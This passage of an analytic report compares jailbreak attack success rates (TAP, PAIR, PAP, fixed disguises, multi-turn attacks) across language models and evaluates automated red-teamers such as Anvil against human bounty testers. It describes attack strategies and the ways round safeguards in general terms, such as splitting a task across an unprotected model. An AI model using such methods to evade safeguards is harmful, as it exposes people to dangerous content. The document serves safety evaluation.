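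The last row averages the results of two attacks, so it understates the share of requests that someone could break by trying both. The exact share depends on how many requests both attacks broke. It is between 8.8% and 16.4% for Fable 5.1, between 8.5% and 11.5% for Opus 4.8, and between 5.0% and 5.4% for Fable 5.

Fixed disguises almost never worked. The six disguises together broke at most about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, counting every success as a different request. Franco contrasts them with adaptive attacks, which learn from the target's refusals. Adaptation can't be the whole explanation, though, since PAP gets no feedback and still came close to TAP on Fable 5.1. TAP, PAIR and PAP all put the request in a new context that makes it seem legitimate, whereas three of the six disguises only change the form of the text, and the other three aren't tailored to the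 request.

TAP's first round also produced more successes against each model than either later round. Franco gives first-round counts of 247 out of 477 for Fable 5 and 364 out of 670 for Fable 5.1, just over half for each. These shares are approximate because the totals don't match the 393 and 685 in the main results. An attacker can therefore find many of these jailbreaks in a single round, but three rounds are too few to show that further attempts wouldn't help. Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N attack was still succeeding on new requests after thousands of attempts.

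### What the judges changed

The panel rejected a large part of what the scoring model had flagged, and the share varied widely between attacks. Dividing the final ASR by the share confirmed gives the ASR that Franco would have reported without the panel:

| Attack and target | Flags the panel confirmed | ASR without the panel | ASR with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Opus 4.8 | 15.5% | 49% | 7.66% |
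| PAIR, Fable 5 | 29.6% | 16% | 4.70% |
| TAP, Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 16% | 8.52% |
| TAP, Fable 5 | 59.9% | 8.4% | 5.02% |
| TAP, Fable 5.1 | 93.8% | 9.3% | 8.75% |
| PAP, Opus 4.8 | 55.2% | 5.4% | 3.00% |
| PAP, Fable 5 | 54.1% | 0.8% | 0.42% |
| PAP, Fable 5.1 | 71.8% | 10.6% | 7.63% |

Without the panel's review, PAIR would have appeared to break half of the requests on Opus 4.8 and to be three times as effective as TAP, but after the review it was slightly less effective than TAP. The panel probably confirmed so few of PAIR's flagged replies because PAIR could send up to 96 prompts for one request, which gave the scoring model many chances to flag a harmless reply.

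The five judges differed in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro, Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each called between 58% and 67% of the 6,840 flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20% harmful. The panel confirmed 3,217 replies, and Gemini can have judged at most about 1,370 of them harmful, so more than half of the confirmations needed all four of the other judges to agree. Requiring all five votes would make Gemini's vote decisive in most cases.

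Because Franco kept every vote, it is possible to see how the results for TAP and PAP together depend on the rule:

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on how many votes the rule requires. Opus 4.8 has the highest ASR when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 does when three or more are required. Under the lenient rules, the two models are less than half a percentage point apart, which could easily be chance, so it is safer to call them tied. The gap under the stricter rules is too large to call a tie. Half of Fable 5.1's confirmed jailbreaks got all five votes, compared with about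 a quarter of Opus 4.8's, so more of the Opus 4.8 cases were borderline.

### Prompts that got no reply

Counting only the attempts that got a reply, which can be a written refusal, nearly removes the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under TAP. It has much less effect on the gaps under PAP:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
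| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAP, attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under PAP, Fable 5.1's rate is still about 14 times Fable 5's. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion, and much less in how well they resist a search.

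This correction assumes that the prompts without a reply were much like the others. If Fable 5 returned nothing mainly for the prompts most likely to work, the remaining prompts were an easier test for it than for Opus 4.8, and 9.74% is too low for a fair comparison. For a company choosing a model, a missing reply is also protection, provided that the model still answers harmless requests. Franco's list has no harmless requests, so it can't test whether the model does. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that scores models on both harmful and harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

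### Where each model is weak

The overall rates hide large differences between kinds of harm. The table gives the ASR per attempt for six of the ten categories:

| Category | Opus 4.8, TAP | Fable 5, TAP | Fable 5.1, TAP | Opus 4.8, PAP | Fable 5, PAP | Fable 5.1, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
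| Crime and fraud | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| Hate, harassment and bias | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| Advice and manipulation | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 8.2% |
| Privacy | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The models differ even more by subcategory. With TAP and PAP combined, 21.9% of attempts on exploit development succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against either Fable model. Fable 5.1's worst subcategory was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three models on misinformation, where 21.7% succeeded.

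A single ranking would therefore mislead a company concerned mainly with one kind of harm. For a security product, Fable 5.1 looks much safer than Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5.1 has a higher overall ASR. Fable 5.1 also improved on Fable 5 in one area but got worse in others. TAP's success rate on child safety roughly halved, while PAP's success rate on crime and fraud rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

### How far the comparison with Fable 5.1 can be trusted

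Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of a 32-billion-parameter one. Part of the rise in attack success rate may come from this change. Changing the attacker had a very large effect in Hu and colleagues' tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the two attackers they compared differed much more in ability than Franco's did.

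Franco gives some reasons to think the target itself changed. The two attackers are similar in size and origin, and a stronger attacker should not have made child-safety attacks less successful. Franco also argues that a stronger attacker would have raised the success rates of TAP and PAP about equally. Among attempts with a reply, Fable 5.1's success rate is 13.8 times Fable 5's under PAP but only 1.2 times under TAP. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because PAP gets only one attempt per request and so depends more on how well the attacker writes. TAP can make up for a poor writer by trying again.

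The TAP results are also hard to compare because the two campaigns used different scoring models. For Fable 5.1, the attacker also served as the scoring model, and the panel confirmed nearly all of its flags. For Fable 5, the panel rejected 40% of the scoring model's flags. A flag can end the search, so wrong flags may have stopped some attacks on Fable 5 that would have succeeded later. If every attack cut short by a wrong flag had succeeded, TAP's ASR on Fable 5 would have been 8.4%, almost the same as on Fable 5.1. The PAP campaigns shared one scoring model, so the difference in resistance to persuasion is better supported. Franco considers only the direction of that difference defensible, not its exact size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done this.

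The panel checks only flagged replies, so it can't catch a successful attack that the scoring model missed. It can also be wrong about the replies it confirms, and nobody has checked a large sample by hand for all three models. Franco read some of Fable 5.1's replies to PAP that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or a warning but then usually gave the requested content, so an auditor who read only the openings would have marked them as safe.

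Finally, Franco attacked the models through an API without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that a finished product may have. The rates would probably be lower against such a product.

### Fixed attacks on four companies' models

Fixed attacks still work on some models, even though fixed disguises failed on two Claude models. In the FAR.AI campaign, Timm and colleagues found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without using adaptive search. Their attacks combine techniques from a set of 67, such as personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages, while Franco applied the disguises one at a time.

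The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains, covering weapons and cyberattacks. Combinations that worked on at least half of the requests in a domain went on to 24 new ones, and the survivors faced all 72 in that domain. In addition to the 1,000 random combinations, an experienced red-teamer wrote 500. The number that reached the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak in at least one domain was:

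| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but far more efficiently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the campaign, estimates that an attacker with the same toolkit would spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It estimates more than $14,000 for the other two models, if such a jailbreak exists.

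The judge probably makes these counts too low. On 600 replies that people had labelled, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it misses successes at that rate for every attack, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The labelled sample contained no real successes against Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so it can't be used to estimate the judge's miss rate for those models.

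Zero successes in 1,000 random combinations is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so the sample could have missed several hundred thousand universal jailbreaks. The result is also consistent with Franco's 393 TAP successes against Fable 5. A universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a dangerous domain, whereas TAP writes a new prompt for every request, and many requests on Franco's list concern milder harms.

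### One prompt or a whole conversation

Cisco tested 15 closed models, whose weights are not public, with both single prompts and multi-turn conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.19% for single prompts and 11.16% for multi-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, 2.74% and 24.68% on GPT-5.4, and 18.10% and 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro. A tester who used only single prompts would have rated Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as nearly equal.

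The three Amazon Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts, by almost 35 percentage points in one case. This probably reflects differences between the two sets of attacks, since an attacker with several turns can always stop after the first. The 6,986 multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, so the multi-turn figures are less precise than the number of attacks suggests. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn ASR by 45 percentage points, so a result for a model applies only to the configuration tested.

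*aiXamine* (2026) found the same contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. It evaluated many models on a scale where 100 is the most robust. Gemini 3 scored 94.90 on a collection of fixed jailbreaks and 20 on PAIR, an adaptive attack. GPT-5 scored 98.82 and 75, and Claude 4.5 scored 99.52 and 96.

For the newest models, the best public figures come from Gray Swan, whose tests draw on attacks that people wrote in its competitions. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%, respectively. These rates can't be ranked with Franco's, although they look similar, because Gray Swan's requests are far more dangerous and its attacks come from people.

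### Cyber misuse and open-weight models

Scale AI's test covers only cyber misuse. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts combine eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, with 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. One language model judged the replies and counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

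The worst result was 44%, for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Franco's cybersecurity rates for TAP span a similar range, from 0.6% for Fable 5 to 11.4% for Opus 4.8. The two sets of results are only roughly comparable because TAP can try many prompts for a request, while Scale AI didn't revise its prompts after a refusal. Scale AI also used a single judge, which Franco's panel results show can raise the ASR a great deal. But the judge would have to be implausibly inconsistent across models to produce the whole gap between 1% and 44%.

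Other campaigns have also found open-weight models easier to break. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including chemical weapons and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compared three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8, first on public benchmarks and then with an attacker agent that revised its approach after each failure. On the benchmarks, Claude scored 94.95 out of 100, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within 1.4 points of it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 78.90. The agent then tried about 60 ideas on each model and found 6 confirmed failures for Claude, 27 for Kimi, 31 for Nemotron and 40 for DeepSeek. Kimi and Nemotron each had more than four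 times as many failures as Claude, despite their similar benchmark scores. When OpenAI announced *GPT-Red* in July 2026, it similarly wrote that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

The samples in the Ubicloud study are tiny, but the gap between Claude and the other models is too wide to be chance. The gap reflects more than refusals, because the failures also include false statements copied from a doctored source, and harmful or secret text that appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. The study also compares a commercial service with models that have few safeguards, and its researchers suspect this explains most of the gap.

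Open-weight models can have strong safety training. In *aiXamine*, two open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99 against PAIR, higher than Claude 4.5. But these scores apply only to the models as released, and anyone with the weights can alter a model so that it stops refusing. Both attacker models Franco used were Qwen models altered in this way.

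## Do automated campaigns find more than human red-teamers?

Human red-teamers do better than automation that doesn't learn from its failures. In FAR.AI's campaign, for example, an expert's combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks far more often than random combinations. Automated attackers that read each refusal and try something else compete much better with people, and in 2026 Anthropic tested one against its paid human red-teamers.

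### Anvil and the bug bounties

Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting ways past its safeguards. In February 2026, it set a goal of building a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal covered classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons and had a deadline of January 1, 2027. To decide whether it had met the goal, the company would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. It was only moderately confident it would succeed, but declared the goal met on October 6.

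*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, summarises Anthropic's technical post about Anvil, a system that runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel. Each session sends requests to the target, reads the replies and changes its approach, and researchers can give it some strategies to start from.

For the main comparison, Anthropic took eight harmful questions from its bounties and three generations of the classifiers it uses in production, which makes 24 combinations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) adds that the human side consisted of the best submissions from bounties held between April 20 and September 11. Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside experts on cyberattacks and on attempts to extract the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The results were:

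| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 24 combinations of question and classifier | Best bounty submissions | More severe in 23, equal in 1 |
| Universal jailbreaks for the biology classifiers | Best two candidates | Three candidates, more severe on average and at worst |
| Cyberattacks, 24 combinations of task and model | 11 successes claimed in 22 tried, 2 accepted | 24 successes |
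| Requests before the first substantial leak of reasoning | About 102,200 | 435 |

Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find biology jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, and weaker ones for three others.

The human baseline is small, since 430 hours over seven weeks is about 61 hours a week, the work of one and a half full-time testers. Anthropic's earlier classifier tests took far more time, with an estimated 3,000 hours or more in the study by Sharma and colleagues and over 1,700 hours in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Elapsed times aren't comparable either, because Anvil's sessions run in parallel, so the cost of each campaign would be a better basis for comparison. However, Anvil's findings were also more severe on average at an equal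 number of requests, so its advantage didn't come only from making more attempts.

The 24 combinations also amount to fewer than 24 independent tests, because an attacker that does well on a question against one classifier will probably do well on it against another. Even if there are only eight independent tests, such a one-sided result is unlikely to be due to luck.

### Reading the request counts

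In the reasoning test, Anvil needed 1/235 as many requests as the experts. The experts made 102,200 requests in over 27 hours, or about one per second. That is too fast to type by hand, so they were almost certainly running scripts. The test therefore mostly compares an adaptive agent with people directing simpler automation.

Each figure is also a single waiting time, and waiting times vary enormously. Suppose every request has the same independent chance of success, $\lambda_A$ for Anvil and $\lambda_H$ for the experts. If the first successes come after $n_A$ and $n_H$ requests, an approximate 95% confidence interval for Anvil's advantage is

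$$\frac{1}{39}\cdot\frac{n_H}{n_A} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_H} \;\le\; 39\cdot\frac{n_H}{n_A}.$$

With these numbers, Anvil could be anywhere from 6 to about 9,000 times as efficient. The interval excludes equal efficiency, but it is so wide that the figure of 235 means little by itself.

On a better measure, Anvil succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 tasks within the number of requests the experts needed for their first success. Over the whole campaign, the experts sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil about 132,000. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe, and Anthropic itself describes Anvil's advantage here as efficiency and scale.

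### More severe findings, fewer kinds

Anthropic also had Claude describe the strategies in samples of human and Anvil attacks on the biology classifiers and group them into 54 kinds. People found 48 of these kinds and Anvil found 36. Both found 30 of them, so 18 came only from people and 6 only from Anvil.

Anvil's average score was higher than the human red-teamers' for 21 of the 30 strategies that both found. The strategies that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people found. But a developer who relied on Anvil alone would have missed more than a third of the strategies people found, and a weak strategy can become strong when someone improves it.

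The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both sides missed. Anvil found 30 of the 48 human strategies, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all the strategies that exist, its 36 imply a total of

$$\frac{48 \times 36}{30} \approx 58,$$

which leaves about four that nobody found. This is probably too low. The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent, but both sides are likely to find the easy strategies, and Anvil may have started from ideas that people had already tried. The counts also depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies and how many attacks it sampled from each side.

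### When the company builds the attacker, the target and the scoring

Anthropic built Anvil and the classifiers, chose the human baseline, defined severity and decided that it had met its own goal. Radar Digital points out that nobody has independently validated the result. The severity scores are a particular concern because the field has no agreed framework for describing severity, as Anthropic acknowledged when it published its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks.

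In the cyber test, the experts' success rate depended heavily on the definition of success. Two expert teams spent more than 225 hours on the test and reported success in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried (50%). Anthropic counted a success only if the protected target carried out every step itself. When Anthropic checked the transcripts, it found that in nine of the 11 the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, for part of the work, which left two successes (9%).

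Anthropic's rule makes sense for measuring what one model's safeguards prevent, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it and would give part of the job to an unprotected model. Anvil's 24 out of 24 is the better result under either count, and each first success took only half an hour to three and a half hours.

Anvil and the human red-teamers may also have worked under different conditions in the biology test. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak in its model safety bounty, and judges the submissions itself. If the 2026 bounties had similar terms, participants had a reason to look for one method that worked on many questions, whereas the main comparison is based on the most severe answer to each question. Anvil's developers could learn from months of human submissions before finishing the system, and Anvil has tools for getting information about the classifiers'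 scores that a bounty hunter may lack.

Commercial interest doesn't obviously favour Anvil, however. Each severe finding is a flaw in Anthropic's own product, and a company that only wanted to look safe would have little reason to publicise 23 of them. There is good evidence that Anvil finds serious weaknesses quickly, but much weaker evidence that it would beat equally well-paid people with the same access and instructions. An outside group could test this by mixing the human and automated transcripts and having graders score them without knowing which is which.

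### People and programs in other contests

A year earlier, the evidence favoured human red-teamers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with automated attacks and with a human competition that had $20,000 in prizes. The competition set 40 challenges in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks. Competitors submitted one text at a time, watched the agent's reasoning and tool use, and then revised the text. When a text succeeded, they tried to make it as short as possible. According to the paper, automated attacks follow the same cycle.

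Together, the competitors got past every defence in the competition. The paper concludes from this and earlier tests that people are often the most effective attackers, especially when a defence changes with context or a system is too complex for current automated methods. But a defence counted as broken once any competitor broke it, so the human side benefited from having many people try each challenge, much as Best-of-N benefits from trying thousands of altered prompts. The result therefore gives little evidence of how a typical tester compares with a program.

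Humans have also lost their lead on at least one test of prompt injection. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red was succeeding in far more of the scenarios from a public contest than human attackers had.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares approaches within one platform, Crucible, where users try to solve security challenges. Its unit is the user/challenge pair, meaning everything one user did on one challenge:

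| Approach | Pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | – | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |

The automated approaches did better on most types of challenge, though the margin varied widely. However, users chose their own approach, and only 3% to 5% of them automated anything. People who can write an attack script are probably more skilled than the average user, so they might also have solved more challenges by hand.

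The lower rate for mixed approaches is just as hard to interpret. Manual work may make users less successful, or the mixed group may contain more of the hard challenges, because a user who solves a challenge with the first script never needs to try anything else. In every case a person decided what to automate, so the study compares people with and without tools and can't show how an autonomous attacker such as Anvil would do.

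### What happens when the target is more capable than the attacker?

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how red-teaming might change as models improve faster than people. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, of many sizes and families, using attacks in which the attacker imitates a human red-teamer.

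More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also tended to succeed more often. This fits the idea that this kind of attack depends heavily on persuasion.

From these results, Panfilov and colleagues derived a curve that predicts the ASR against a given target from the capability gap. A logistic curve is a simple example of the shape. If $c_A$ is the attacker's capability and $c_T$ the target's, then

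$$\log\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = a + b\,(c_A - c_T).$$

Fitting such a curve means choosing $a$ and $b$ to match the success rates of many attackers on one target as closely as possible. The parameter $a$ describes how easily an equally capable attacker can break the target, and $b$ describes how much each unit of capability matters.

If $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ (invented values) and each new generation of models gains one unit, a person who starts level with the target succeeds half the time. The same person succeeds 12% of the time against the next generation and 1.8% of the time against the one after that. An attacker model that improves along with the target stays at 50%. The worry behind the study is that ordinary prompt-writing may stop working when targets surpass the people who test them.

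The forecast for people depends on two assumptions that experiments between models can't test. The first is that human ability can be measured on the same scale as a model's, even though a person can be worse than a model at exam questions and still better at spotting an unusual weakness in its defences. The second is that future targets will have similar curves. But better safety training would lower $a$, and the capability gap doesn't determine how much safety training a developer does.

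Several results from 2026 fit the prediction. Anthropic found that Anvil usually broke through more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. Replacing the attacker made a similar difference for Jailbreak-Zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human red-teamers seem to be finding less. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 for their successes in a 2025 public challenge on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had 339 participants and over 300,000 chats. The expert teams in the 2026 cyber test sent more than 42,000 requests and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

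But the safeguards changed along with the models and can account for much of this. Anthropic ran Anvil on cyber tasks with the target's safeguards on and off, with the same capability gap between attacker and target in both conditions. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold.

Newer models aren't always harder to break. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's tests, though Franco had also changed the attacker. A product's first filter may also be much less capable than the model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, describes lightweight classifiers that screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to ones that use more compute. An attacker may therefore be less capable than the target model but much more capable than the filter. So the 2026 results fit the prediction that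 human testers will fall behind, but they don't show that the capability gap is the reason.

### Repeating the test after every change

The clearest practical advantage of automated campaigns is that developers can repeat them. A bounty takes weeks, while a developer may have only hours or days to test a model before release. When Anthropic was improving the classifiers that protect its models' private reasoning, it kept a library of 79 Anvil sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. The library cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours, and the safeguard versions still ranked in the same order.

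Anthropic found that the classifiers improved much less against Anvil when it could adapt than against fixed attacks, so a developer who only replayed old attacks would have thought the problem almost solved. The share of replayed attacks that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. When Anvil could adapt, the number of requests it needed before half its sessions produced a substantial leak roughly tripled, from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1.

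The third measure was the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning in real API traffic. It fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. This is useful evidence because Anvil's developers didn't write those requests. But Anthropic made other improvements in the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole fall.

### What people still supply

People choose the questions Anvil tries to answer and define what counts as success. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgment, partly because red-teaming has no standard measure of success. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but disputes over real jailbreaks support it, because more attempts can't settle a disagreement about what a safeguard was supposed to prevent. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported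 that shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safety layer. Anthropic disputed the claim.

People also question the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do. For example, the nine cyber successes that Anthropic rejected count as failures by the experts if the question is whether one protected model will do the whole job, but they also show that an attacker can do the job by combining models. A search that rewards only success with one protected model provides no incentive to report these combined attacks.

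Anthropic also gave several early versions of its classifiers to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and reports that their red-teamers found a range of vulnerabilities, some before deployment and some after. Those tests date from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before Anvil, so they don't show that the same people would find something Anvil misses today. The 18 strategies that only bounty participants found are more direct evidence that people can find attacks Anvil misses.

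For now, auditing judges is another human task. Human reviewers were needed to expose the errors that Llama Guard kept repeating on some of Jailbreak-Zero's prompts. A stronger judge would make fewer such errors, but someone would still have to measure its error rate.

Anvil's results are also hard for outsiders to reproduce, because the attacker is a Claude model with safeguards. When Anthropic left those safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Independent testers need special access from a developer to use an attacker this strong. Without it, they have to choose between human testers and weaker models, such as the altered Qwen models that Franco used.
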